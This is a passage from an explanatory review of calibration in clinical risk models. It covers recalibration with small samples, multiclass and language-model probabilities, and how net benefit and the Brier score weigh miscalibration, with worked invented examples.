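Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score by 3.7% but made the average log loss slightly worse, likely because its curve can start at 0% or end at 100%, where log loss penalizes a wrong prediction without limit. That penalty is probably appropriate for patients, since telling someone that an event is impossible is a serious error if it then happens. Venn–Abers avoids predictions of 0% and 100% by running the regression twice, once with each possible outcome for the new patient.

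Results for Venn–Abers differ between the two comparisons. In CalArena, it barely improved on the original predictions for tabular data. The difference may arise partly because CalArena ranked methods by the Brier score, which penalizes extreme errors less heavily. Beta calibration performed well in both comparisons, and both showed that strong models may gain little or nothing from any correction.

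Manokhin and Grønhaug also note that they took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the recalibrated models learned from fewer cases than the originals. Some of the harm may therefore come from the smaller training set rather than the correction.

### When there are only a few hundred patients

In a German study of donor kidneys, Schliephacke and colleagues fitted three corrections to a small calibration sample of 490 donors and tested them on another 817.

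| Model | Intercept before | Slope before | Intercept after Platt scaling | Slope after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.01 | 1.02 | −0.14 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 1.82 | −0.28 | 0.88 |

Platt scaling greatly improved the calibration of the random forest, whose predictions had been too close together, but slightly worsened that of logistic regression, which had needed no correction. It also raised the calibration slope of a single decision tree from 0.13 to 0.98. After Platt scaling, all the models slightly overestimated the chance of a transplant, although the share of kidneys transplanted was almost the same in both samples.

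These shifts could be due to chance. With 490 donors, the standard error of the estimated intercept is roughly 0.13, about the size of the change for logistic regression.

Isotonic regression gave calibration slopes of 0.51 to 0.83, so its predictions were too extreme, as expected when a flexible method is fitted to few cases. Temperature scaling was inconsistent. It happened to bring the random forest's intercept close to 0 but left the boosted trees' intercept at 0.49.

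In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim examined the effect of sample size more systematically. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on millions of simulated tables. They take the development data as a prompt and predict risks for new patients without further fitting. Ebrahim preregistered a simulation comparing three such models with established methods, including a penalized logistic regression. He measured how far each correction moved the predictions toward or away from the known true risks.

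Recalibration on 500 patients helped a lot only when the model was poor. For a logistic regression developed on 200 patients with a 3% event rate, it cut the average calibration error from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8. It made little difference for models developed on 500 patients, and it increased the error by 0.4 to 1.1 points for most models developed on 3,000 patients.

With only 100 patients for recalibration, every method worsened the models developed on 500 patients. In one case with a 10% event rate, logistic recalibration raised a foundation model's error from 1.5 to 3.5 points. Isotonic regression was the worst method with both 100 and 500 patients.

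In this part of the simulation, the recalibration patients came from the same population as the development patients. Recalibrating a model developed on 3,000 patients therefore replaced a level and spread learned from 3,000 people with estimates from 500. A little arithmetic shows when the exchange pays. If a model's intercept is wrong by d, correcting it with local data replaces that error with the chance error of the new estimate. On average, this helps only if d is larger than the standard error:

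standard error ≈ 1 / √(N × average of p(1 − p))

For patients like those in the invented example, this is about 0.37 with 100 local patients and 0.17 with 500. The example model's error of 0.53 is worth correcting with either sample. If the model's odds were only 15% too high, an error of 0.14, both samples would be too small to justify a correction. Estimating the slope as well adds another source of error. With 100 patients, the slope's 95% interval would extend about 0.7 on either side of the estimate.

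Chance affects isotonic regression even more. A random sample of 100 of the invented patients would include about 40 with a predicted risk of 5% and two with a predicted risk of 70%. There is a 30% chance that none of the 40 would have the event, and isotonic regression would then give a risk of 0% to every future patient whose original prediction was 5%. There is about a one-in-three chance that both patients at 70% would have the event, and it would then give a risk of 100% to every future patient whose original prediction was 70%.

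Local data help far more when the population differs. Ebrahim also tested the models on real patient groups with different event rates. In a stroke trial, 80% of patients in one group died or became dependent on care, compared with 55% in the other. Every model was badly miscalibrated, whatever the size of its development sample. Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients cut the average gap from 20–22 percentage points to 1.4–2.3. In sepsis patients, whose death rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, it cut the gap from 12–14 points to 2.5–3.3. Recalibration on 100 patients helped less.

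These results suggest why general benchmarks and small clinical studies can favor different methods. The benchmarks fit and test each correction on different parts of the same dataset, so the event rate hardly changes. The correction mostly has to fix the spread of the predictions or a bend in the calibration curve, and a third parameter can be worth estimating. At a new hospital, a model's predicted risks are often much too high or too low overall, and adjusting one parameter can remove most of that error. The hospital may also have only 15 events among 500 patients, too few to show where a curve bends.

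Shifting the intercept is the safest choice for a hospital with a few dozen events and clear evidence that the predicted risks are too high or too low. Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration with at least 500 local patients if the development sample was small or the population differs, and no recalibration if the development sample was large and came from the same population. The number of events would be a better guide than the number of patients, as it is for validation sample sizes. Beta calibration and splines make sense once there are enough events to show a bend in the calibration curve, and isotonic regression makes sense only in very large samples.

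Statistical tests offer limited help with the decision. Ebrahim tried recalibrating a model if the Cox test rejected its calibration, then flagging it if EDGE still found an error. Of the flagged models, 86% to 88% were inadequately calibrated. But only about half of the recalibrated models that were not flagged were adequately calibrated.

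## Images, language models and outcomes with several classes

Many medical models choose among several diagnoses rather than predicting a single event, and some of the newest take images or notes as input and produce text. Before checking such a model's calibration, researchers have to decide which probability to check and what it refers to.

### Three diagnoses instead of one event

Sometimes a pregnancy test is positive but an ultrasound scan can't locate the pregnancy. Most of these pregnancies are either failing or in the womb but too early to see. A minority are ectopic, meaning they are growing outside the womb. This is the most dangerous of the three outcomes but seldom the most likely. A model for these women gives a probability for each outcome, and the three add up to 100%.

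Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, set out three definitions of calibration for such a model.

**Top-label calibration**, the kind that top-label ECE measures, concerns only the diagnosis that the model ranks first.

**Class-wise calibration** applies the two-outcome definition to each diagnosis separately. Of the women with a 5% predicted risk of ectopic pregnancy, 5% should have one, and the same should hold for every other predicted risk and for the other two outcomes.

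**Full calibration**, or canonical calibration, considers the predicted probabilities of all outcomes together. Among women given a 70% probability of a failing pregnancy, 25% of an intrauterine pregnancy and 5% of an ectopic pregnancy, the three outcomes should occur in those proportions.

The first can hold while the second fails. In a new invented example, 1,000 patients have a pregnancy of unknown location, and a model gives each of them one of two predictions.

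| Women | | Failing | Intrauterine | Ectopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Predicted | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| | Observed | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 500 | Predicted | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| | Observed | 20% | 70% | 10% |

The model is 70% confident in its first choice for every woman and is right for 700 of the 1,000, so its top-label calibration is perfect. It also meets a stricter version from *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), which requires the 70% to hold separately for each diagnosis the model names as its first choice. But it predicted 20 ectopic pregnancies and 100 occurred. A clinic that closely followed up women with a predicted ectopic risk of 5% or more would classify all 100 of those women as low risk.

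When the second or third most likely diagnosis is the dangerous one, a clinician needs at least class-wise calibration for that diagnosis. If the only decision is whether to watch for an ectopic pregnancy, this means moderate calibration for a single event.

Researchers should report the calibration error for the dangerous diagnosis separately, because the usual summary, class-wise ECE as Silva Filho and colleagues define it, averages the ECE over all diagnoses. In the example, the ECE is 0.04 for failing, 0.04 for intrauterine and 0.08 for ectopic pregnancies, an average of 0.053. If the model also covered seven very rare diagnoses with almost no error, the average would fall to 0.016, but the model would still miss every ectopic pregnancy.

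Class-wise calibration can hold while full calibration fails. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with six equally common lists of predicted probabilities. Two of the lists give the first diagnosis a probability of 10%. The first diagnosis actually occurs in 20% of patients whose list ranks the third diagnosis as the most likely, and in none of those whose list ranks the second as the most likely. The average is 10%, so the predictions pass the class-wise check. But a doctor who treats the first diagnosis at a predicted risk of 15% or more would miss every patient in the first group who needed treatment.

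*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* recommends considering full calibration when the right action depends on less likely outcomes with severe consequences. That is a good reason, but few clinical datasets are large enough to check full calibration. Splitting each probability into steps of 10 percentage points gives 100 possible bins for three diagnoses and 1,750 for five, and most of these bins would contain few patients or none.

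### Checking several outcomes in practice

Medical statisticians instead extend the calibration intercept and slope. They choose one outcome as a reference, here intrauterine pregnancy (I), and compare the others, ectopic (E) and failing (F), with it:

log(new risk of E / new risk of I) = a + b × log(risk of E / risk of I) + c × log(risk of F / risk of I)

A second equation does the same for failing pregnancies. Ideally, a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0. With k outcomes, the equations have k × (k − 1) coefficients in total, which is 2 for a two-outcome model, 6 for three outcomes and 20 for five. Because of the extra term c, recalibration can also change how well the model discriminates, whereas logistic recalibration of a two-outcome model leaves the AUROC unchanged.

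*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) applied this to M4, a model built on only 197 women, 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy. In 873 women at another London hospital, the intercept for ectopic versus intrauterine pregnancy was 0.86 and the slope was 0.44. Ectopic pregnancies were therefore more common relative to intrauterine ones than M4 predicted, and its predictions were far too extreme, as expected with so few cases. Logistic recalibration raised the slope to 0.98, after correction for optimism.

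They also drew a calibration curve for each outcome. Each curve is an average, because women with the same predicted risk of ectopic pregnancy can have different actual risks depending on how the model divides the remaining probability between the other outcomes.

Christodoulou, Bobdiwala and colleagues (2020), in *External validation of models to predict the outcome of pregnancies*, compared M4 with its successor, M6, in 2,602 women at eight British hospitals. They counted 334 of the pregnancies (13%) as ectopic, including 72 that doctors never located. At the 5% threshold, M6 with a progesterone measurement identified 96% of the ectopic pregnancies, and M4 identified 80%. M6 also flagged more of the other women, 35% compared with 24%. The team assessed calibration on the ectopic risk alone, which suits a decision based on that risk. A top-label check would mostly have tested how well the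 models separate failing from intrauterine pregnancies.

Combining outcomes is another way to match the calibration check to the clinical decision. ADNEX gives probabilities for a benign tumor and four kinds of malignant tumor, and *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* adds the four together to check the overall risk of malignancy. This is enough for deciding whether to treat a tumor as cancer, but it doesn't show whether the separate probabilities for early and advanced cancers, which need different operations, are well calibrated.

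The definition of calibration also affects which correction looks best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) describes earlier results in which temperature scaling had better top-label calibration than vector scaling but worse class-by-class calibration. Vector scaling can raise the probability of one underestimated diagnosis because it gives each class its own multiplier and shift, while temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class.

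### A misleading split in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied neural networks that predict which of 25 conditions a patient has during a stay in intensive care. A patient can have several conditions at once, so each condition is a separate yes-or-no prediction. One network used medical records, another used chest X-rays, and a third, MedFuse, combined the two.

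MedFuse discriminated best, with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for records alone and 0.65 for X-rays alone. Its average ECE was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for records and 9.4 for X-rays. The team also calculated the error separately for patients with and without each condition. For MedFuse, it was 49.2 points for those with the condition and 8.9 for those without. They concluded that a low overall ECE hides severe miscalibration in patients with the condition.

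The split does not support that conclusion, because a calibration check has to group patients by their predicted risk. The study's formal definition groups patients by predicted class, but its estimate groups them by the condition they actually have. Among patients who have a condition, the event rate is 100% by definition, so any predicted risk below 100% counts as an error, even if it is correct.

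In the 1,000 invented patients from the first section, correcting the predicted risks to 3%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 60% makes them match the event rates in all five groups, so the ECE is 0. But the average predicted risk is 20.8% among the 90 patients who had the event and 7.8% among the 910 who did not, so the split measure gives errors of 79.2 and 7.8 points for a perfectly calibrated model. The original model predicted 50% too many events, yet its error on this measure among patients who had the event is smaller, at 72.0 points.

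When the gaps come from predicted risks in this way, they obey a simple identity:

event rate × gap with the event − (1 − event rate) × gap without it = event rate − mean predicted risk

If the model is right on average, the right-hand side is 0, and the ratio of the two gaps depends only on how rare the event is. Gastrointestinal hemorrhage, for example, affected 7.08% of the training patients. A model that gave everyone a 7.08% risk would be calibrated in a population with that rate, and its gaps would be 92.9 points for patients with a hemorrhage and 7.1 points for those without. The records-only network had gaps of 91.6 and 6.9 points and an overall ECE of 0.6. Its large gap for patients with a hemorrhage is almost exactly what a calibrated model that discriminates poorly would produce.

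For common conditions, the arithmetic is less exact because the study compares confidence with accuracy, so errors can cancel as they do in top-label ECE. The low overall ECE therefore doesn't prove good calibration for these conditions either. A reliability diagram for each condition would show directly whether its predicted risks are calibrated.

The study also tested selective prediction, in which the model refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. The AUROC among the remaining patients often failed to improve, which the team attributed to miscalibration. But the AUROC can also fail to improve when the model is calibrated. After correction, the most uncertain of the invented patients are the 100 with risks of 30% and 60%. Referring them to a doctor leaves 900 patients whose risks are all low and similar, and the AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.66. The finding is still a useful warning about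 selective prediction for rare conditions.

Giving patients with rare conditions more weight during training reduced the gap for those patients but raised MedFuse's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 2.1 to 4.9 points. Rebalancing the training data harms calibration in a similar way.

### Where a language model's probability comes from

A conventional classifier calculates a probability for each class, whereas a language model produces text, from which researchers can get a probability in three main ways. *CURA* (2026) notes that most studies of clinical language models focus on discrimination and give little attention to the calibration of the resulting risks.

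Before writing each word or part of a word, called a token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the question is whether a patient will die in hospital, researchers can take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 100%. This requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its answer, such as "85% confident", so it can be obtained from any product. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts outcomes in intensive care, explains why stated confidence and token probabilities can differ after training on patient data. Training adjusts the token probabilities with log loss, a strictly proper score, which pushes them toward the true risk. The records contain only outcomes, so they provide no target probability for the written number. Training the model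 to write each outcome as a probability would teach it to state only 0% or 100%. *TRIAGE* also cites a 2024 comparison of six open models on five medical datasets, in which stated probabilities discriminated worse than token probabilities, especially for small models and rare outcomes.

The third method measures agreement across repeated answers. Researchers might ask the model the same question 20 times with some randomness switched on, and count how often each answer appears. With 20 answers, the estimated probability can only change in steps of 5 percentage points, which is too coarse for a risk of 1% or 2%.

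These methods often measure confidence that an answer is right, which differs from the patient's risk. Of the 200 invented patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 24 (12%) had the event. A language model that answered "no event" for all 200 would be right 88% of the time, so 88% would be a calibrated confidence in its answer. Subtracting that confidence from 100% gives the correct risk here. But if the model gave the same answer every time it was asked, agreement between its answers would be 100%, and subtracting that would give a risk of zero.

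A confidence score for several diagnoses loses even more information. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026) asked models how likely a patient's seizures were to come from each of several brain regions. It calculated confidence from the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one region has nearly all the probability. High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Entropy also ignores which diagnosis has which probability, so a woman with a 2% risk of ectopic pregnancy and one with a 70% risk could get the same score.

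### Stated confidence in recent medical studies

Several studies from 2026 found that a model's stated confidence carried almost no information about whether its answer was right, though they mostly tested models released in 2024. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (2026) asked three models whether 2,298 wrist X-rays of children showed a fracture and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence was 79.0 when it was right and 79.2 when it was wrong.

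The study used a model's confidence as the fracture score when the answer was "yes", and 100 minus the confidence when it was "no". The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all three models, no better than guessing. The conversion may partly explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o usually gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the numbers were the chance of a fracture rather than confidence in the answer. If so, a "no" with a score of 10 would mean a 10% chance of fracture, but the conversion would turn it into 90%.

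*Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* (2026) reports a test on breast cancer tissue images in which the models' stated confidence averaged 67.6, although they were right only about half the time. Their confidence was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The paper also cites an earlier study in which agreement across repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79.

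Patients may find it especially hard to notice such errors. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026), the correlation between stated certainty and accuracy was at most 0.12, and the models presented 88% of their worst errors with high confidence. That share ranged from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

Another approach ignores the language model's stated confidence and trains a second model to estimate whether the answer is right. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) does this for clinical tables, using how closely the language model's predictions match those of XGBoost, a program for building boosted trees. XGBoost was right 82.3% of the time and the language model at most 75.3%. Since the method requires running XGBoost anyway, a hospital could take patients' risks directly from XGBoost and check their calibration in the usual way.

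### Chest X-rays at three institutions

Some products give only a verdict, such as "pneumothorax present". A hospital can estimate how often such verdicts are right by checking a sample of its own cases. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*.

Three models (MedGemma, CheXagent and LLaVA-Med) judged whether six findings were present on X-rays from an American intensive-care population, an American outpatient population and a Spanish hospital, giving more than 345,000 judgments. Each institution in turn served as the new hospital, with 25 to 200 local labels available. The study estimated how often the models agreed with the institution's reference labels, separately for each finding and for "present" and "absent" verdicts. Each estimate is an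 average for a type of verdict, so it can't be used to rank individual patients by risk.

Agreement with the labels at two institutions was a poor guide to agreement at a third. In the hardest case, MedGemma in the intensive-care population, data from the other two institutions suggested that 97.0% of judgments would agree with the labels, but only 60.2% did. Differences in how common the findings were probably explain much of the gap. Each finding was present in fewer than 10% of the labeled X-rays at the other two institutions, but in 19% to 97% in intensive care. In Spain, MedGemma reported no findings in 21,862 judgments when asked for a full list, and these judgments usually matched the labels because the findings were rare.

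A simple method that combines local counts with a starting estimate did well:

estimated agreement = (correct local judgments + α) / (local judgments + α + β)

Data from the other institutions help determine α and β. If those data suggest 90% agreement and are given the weight of 10 judgments, α is 9 and β is 1. With 12 of 20 local judgments correct, the estimate is then 21/30, or 70%. In MedGemma's hardest case, this method gave an ECE of 0.08 with 200 local labels, compared with 0.37 for a single pooled average.

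A logistic regression on the local labels alone did equally well, with an average Brier score of 0.0855 compared with 0.0853. A procedure that tried to choose the best of seven methods for each hospital scored 0.108, worse than using either simple method for every hospital. Most of the simple methods' advantage over more elaborate pooling came from the intensive-care data, so three institutions are too few to show that it would hold elsewhere. The nominal 95% intervals for the number of correct judgments were also too narrow, covering the true number 87% of the time, and only 78% in intensive care.

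The wording of the question mattered as much as the hospital. LLaVA-Med's output included none of the six findings in any of 60,070 judgments when it was prompted to describe them all, but was "yes" every time when it was prompted about each finding separately. A hospital that changes the question therefore needs to measure agreement again.

Token probabilities provided some of the missing information about individual images. They separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80 for MedGemma and 0.74 for CheXagent. CheXagent's token probabilities detected the findings themselves in the Spanish X-rays with an AUROC of 0.69. AUROC measures only ranking, so the probabilities would still need a calibration check. The reference labels are also uncertain. Software produced many of them from written reports, and a single reader agreed with them only moderately in a sample chosen to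 include suspected errors.

### Leaving the probability to a conventional model

In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) describe a system for children with suspected appendicitis that uses the language model, Llama 3.1, only to extract facts such as temperature and blood counts from a note. Fixed rules discard impossible values, and an XGBoost model calculates the risk. The team developed the XGBoost model on 580 patients in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the system on another 202 there and on 301 in Düsseldorf.

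| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Share with appendicitis | 43% | 76% |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| Calibration intercept | −2.94 | −0.06 |
| Calibration slope | 1.11 | 0.51 |
| ECE after recalibration on the same patients | 0.039 | 0.026 |

The system ranked patients almost perfectly in Regensburg, but its predicted risks were much too high. The intercept of −2.94 means that patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 5%. In Düsseldorf, the ECE was lower but the predictions were too extreme. If the reported intercept and slope come from the same regression, children with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 17%, which matters when doctors are deciding whom to send home.

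A conventional model therefore isn't guaranteed to be well calibrated, but it gives a predicted risk that researchers can check and correct. Logistic recalibration greatly reduced the ECE at both hospitals, though Bateni and Abdolali acknowledge that they fitted and tested it on the same patients. The language models they used for comparison gave only yes-or-no answers, so the study can't show whether those models' probabilities would have been better or worse calibrated.

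Those answers depended on the order of the facts. Swapping the two halves of each Regensburg note lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 75% to 62% and the hybrid system's from 85% to 81%. In Düsseldorf, the swap raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 71% to 80%, above the hybrid system's 76%. The hybrid system still missed fewer children with appendicitis (17 compared with 41) but gave many more false alarms.

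The test was easier than real use would be. The notes were tables rewritten as text with help from the same Llama model that extracted the facts, and they lacked the abbreviations and contradictions of real notes. The predictors also included length of stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives in the emergency room. Including it may have inflated the AUROC, and the model would need retesting without it.

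The system also uses the language model to write a report for the doctor, and its wording could misrepresent a sound probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how language models put likelihoods and uncertainty into words. Their wording was generally consistent but did not match the probabilities well, particularly when they had to express uncertainty. Supplying the probabilities from a statistical model did not fix this. A report for doctors or patients should therefore include the predicted probability alongside any description of it in words.

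## Weighing miscalibration by its effect on treatment decisions

An error in a predicted risk changes a patient's treatment only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. If doctors treat everyone with a risk of 10% or more, predicting 70% instead of 60% doesn't change the treatment, but predicting 10% instead of 6% does. Net benefit measures the harm these errors do. To calculate it, researchers first have to decide how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed one.

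### From harms to a threshold

Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease does an amount of good B, compared with leaving that patient untreated, and that treating a patient without the disease does an amount of harm H. For a patient with risk p, treatment does more good than harm on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold t, so

t / (1 − t) = H / B, or t = H / (H + B)

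If operating on one ovarian cancer does nine times as much good as an unnecessary operation does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Doctors who choose this threshold accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they operate on.

The threshold therefore depends on the treatment as well as the disease. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, contrast statins, whose harms are fairly small, with major cancer surgery, which calls for a higher threshold. Patients and doctors also weigh the same harms differently, so researchers usually need a range of thresholds. For the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40%. Clinicians using the 5% threshold accept 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, compared with 1.5 at 40%.

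Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of patients with the event whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag). This amounts to setting the threshold at the event rate, regardless of the harms of treatment.

### Net benefit before and after correction

Net benefit counts the patients with the event whom doctors treat and subtracts the unnecessary treatments, weighted by their relative harm:

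net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / all patients

At a 10% threshold, the original model selects 600 of the 1,000 invented patients for treatment, those with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Of these, 78 have the event and 522 do not, so the net benefit is (78 − 522/9)/1,000 = 0.020. This is equivalent to treating 20 patients with the event per 1,000 and nobody without it.

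With the corrected risks of 3%, 6%, 12%, 30% and 60%, doctors would treat only 300 patients, 60 of whom have the event, and the net benefit would rise to 0.033. They would miss 18 more events but avoid 282 unnecessary treatments, which at this threshold would do as much harm as missing 31 events.

| Threshold | Treated, original model | Events among them | Net benefit | Treated, corrected model | Events among them | Net benefit | Net benefit of treating everyone |
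|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 78 | 0.020 | 300 | 60 | 0.033 | −0.011 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 0.000 | 100 | 36 | 0.020 | −0.138 |
| 40% | 100 | 36 | −0.007 | 20 | 12 | 0.007 | −0.517 |

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold, so the original model is no better than that at 20% and is worse at 40%. Both models rank the patients identically, so the AUROC is 0.76 in every row.

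A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with lines for treating everyone and treating nobody. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006. In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026), Hoessly explains where the curves cross by rewriting net benefit as

net benefit = share treated × (event rate among the treated − t) / (1 − t)

A model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody exactly when the event rate among the treated patients is above the threshold, and a higher net benefit than treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the untreated patients is below it. At a threshold of 20%, 60 of the 300 treated patients (20%) have the event, so the net benefit is 0, the same as treating nobody. At a threshold of 40%, 36 of the 100 treated patients (36%) have the event, so the net benefit is negative.

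Overestimation usually causes this kind of harm at thresholds above the overall event rate, because it leads to low-risk patients being treated. Underestimation causes it at low thresholds, because it leaves high-risk patients untreated. If the model's risks were all divided by 100, nobody would reach a 5% threshold and the net benefit would be 0, whereas treating everyone would give 0.042. A model with a milder error can still be useful. ADNEX, for example, underestimated the risk of cancer but had a higher net benefit than both default strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

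A model can beat both default strategies and still lose net benefit to miscalibration. At the 10% threshold, the original model beats them, but correcting it would add 0.013 to its net benefit. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, count this as clinically harmful miscalibration too, although others reserve the term for models that do worse than a default strategy. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting the model's net benefit curve alongside the highest net benefit that any recalibration could reach. The gap shows how much recalibration could gain at each threshold, though it is somewhat optimistic if researchers find the best cutoffs in the same patients they use to measure net benefit.

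Estimates of net benefit also vary by chance. The gain of 0.013 at the 10% threshold has a 95% interval of about 0.004 to 0.022. At the 40% threshold, where only 100 patients contribute to the calculation, the original model's net benefit of −0.007 has an interval of about −0.022 to 0.009. The study is too small to show that the model does harm at that threshold.

### Twice as many men for treatment

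QRISK2 and NICE Framingham estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested them on the records of 2 million patients from 364 general practices. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated men's risk by about 5 percentage points at all ages. At the 20% threshold then in use, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have qualified for treatment under QRISK2, and 206 under NICE Framingham.

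The difference in net benefit was 0.005, equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men with no extra unnecessary treatment. These figures imply that about 15 of the 96 additional men would have developed the disease (15 − 81/4 ≈ −5), an event rate of 16%, which is below the threshold. *Predicting cardiovascular risk in England and Wales*, an earlier study that developed QRISK2, found almost the same rate directly. Among 46,094 men and women whose predicted risk was at least 20% with a modified Framingham score but below 20% with QRISK2, the observed risk was 16.6%.

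Among women, QRISK2 had a net benefit of about 0.002 at the 20% threshold, and NICE Framingham did no better than treating nobody.

The example is well known because NICE Framingham, the less useful model, supposedly ranked patients better. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, citing the 2012 validation. But Collins and Altman wrote that QRISK2's AUROC was about 0.02 higher in both men and women. If they are right, some of QRISK2's advantage came from better discrimination, and the example does not show that a better-calibrated model can be more useful than one that ranks patients better.

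Calibration still explains most of the difference in the number of men selected. NICE Framingham with a 20% cutoff selected about as many men as QRISK2 with a 15% cutoff, and about as many of them developed the disease. Doctors could therefore have avoided much of the overtreatment by raising the cutoff for NICE Framingham to about 25%. This crude recalibration would correct the treatment decisions, but the risk estimates given to patients would still be too high.

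The validation had weaknesses. Only about a fifth of patients had complete data on the main risk factors, and 14% were followed for the full ten years. According to *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, the 2023 British guideline recommends a newer model, QRISK3, and accepts QRISK2 until clinics update their software.

### The case against the Brier score

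Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argued in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that choosing a model for clinical use by its Brier score can select the less useful one. Researchers may be tempted to do so because the Brier score, unlike net benefit, does not require a threshold. In the paper's example, a surgeon must decide whether to remove the lymph nodes near a tumor. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Missing it leads to a recurrence, while removing the nodes is relatively harmless, so a low threshold such as 5% is appropriate.

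The comparison covers two yes-or-no tests and several versions of a prediction model with an AUROC of 0.75. The sensitive test detects 95% of patients with spread but is positive in half of those without it. The specific test detects 50% of patients with spread and is positive in only 5% of those without it.

| Test, model or strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 20% |
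|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
| Model, well calibrated | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 |
| Model, risks too high | 0.171 | 0.158 | 0.116 | 0.042 |
| Model, risks too low | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.000 |
| Treat nobody | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive test, although the sensitive test has a much higher net benefit at a 5% threshold. The Brier score is also better for the model that underestimates risk than for the one that overestimates it, and better for treating nobody than for treating everyone. The tests' scores count a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%, which exaggerates the gap between them. If each result instead counts as the event rate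 among patients who get it, the specific test still has the better score, at 0.117 compared with 0.139 for the sensitive test (lower is better).

### What the Brier score averages

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, answer that the Brier score does measure the quality of decisions, but averages it over every threshold from 0% to 100%. The mathematical result dates from 1966, and their costs follow a 1922 paper on weather warnings. At threshold t, an unnecessary treatment costs t and a missed event costs 1 − t, which keeps the two harms in the ratio that the threshold implies:

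loss at t = (t × false positives + (1 − t) × false negatives) / all patients

The link to the Brier score takes two short integrals. A patient without the event whose predicted risk is p receives unnecessary treatment at every threshold up to p. Adding up the cost over those thresholds gives

∫ t dt from 0 to p = p² / 2

A patient with the event goes untreated at every threshold above p, which costs

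∫ (1 − t) dt from p to 1 = (1 − p)² / 2

Each result is half of that patient's squared error, so

Brier score = 2 × average loss over all thresholds

For the invented patients, the average loss is 0.0371, half the Brier score of 0.0742. The theorem in the paper by Flores and colleagues omits this factor of 2, although their proof ends with it. Millard and colleagues scale the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1, which makes the average loss equal the Brier score. The factor doesn't affect which model scores better, but it matters when converting a Brier score into actual harms.

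The derivation explains Assel and colleagues' results. Half of the thresholds in the average are above 50%, where an unnecessary treatment counts as worse than a missed event. No surgeon would use such a threshold for decisions about the lymph nodes. Even for the invented patients, thresholds above 40% account for 43% of the original model's Brier score.

### Restricting the range

Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. This requires no integration. Researchers raise every predicted risk below a to a and lower every risk above b to b, which is called clipping. With the missing factor restored, the formula is

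average loss from a to b = (Brier score of clipped risks − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2 × (b − a))

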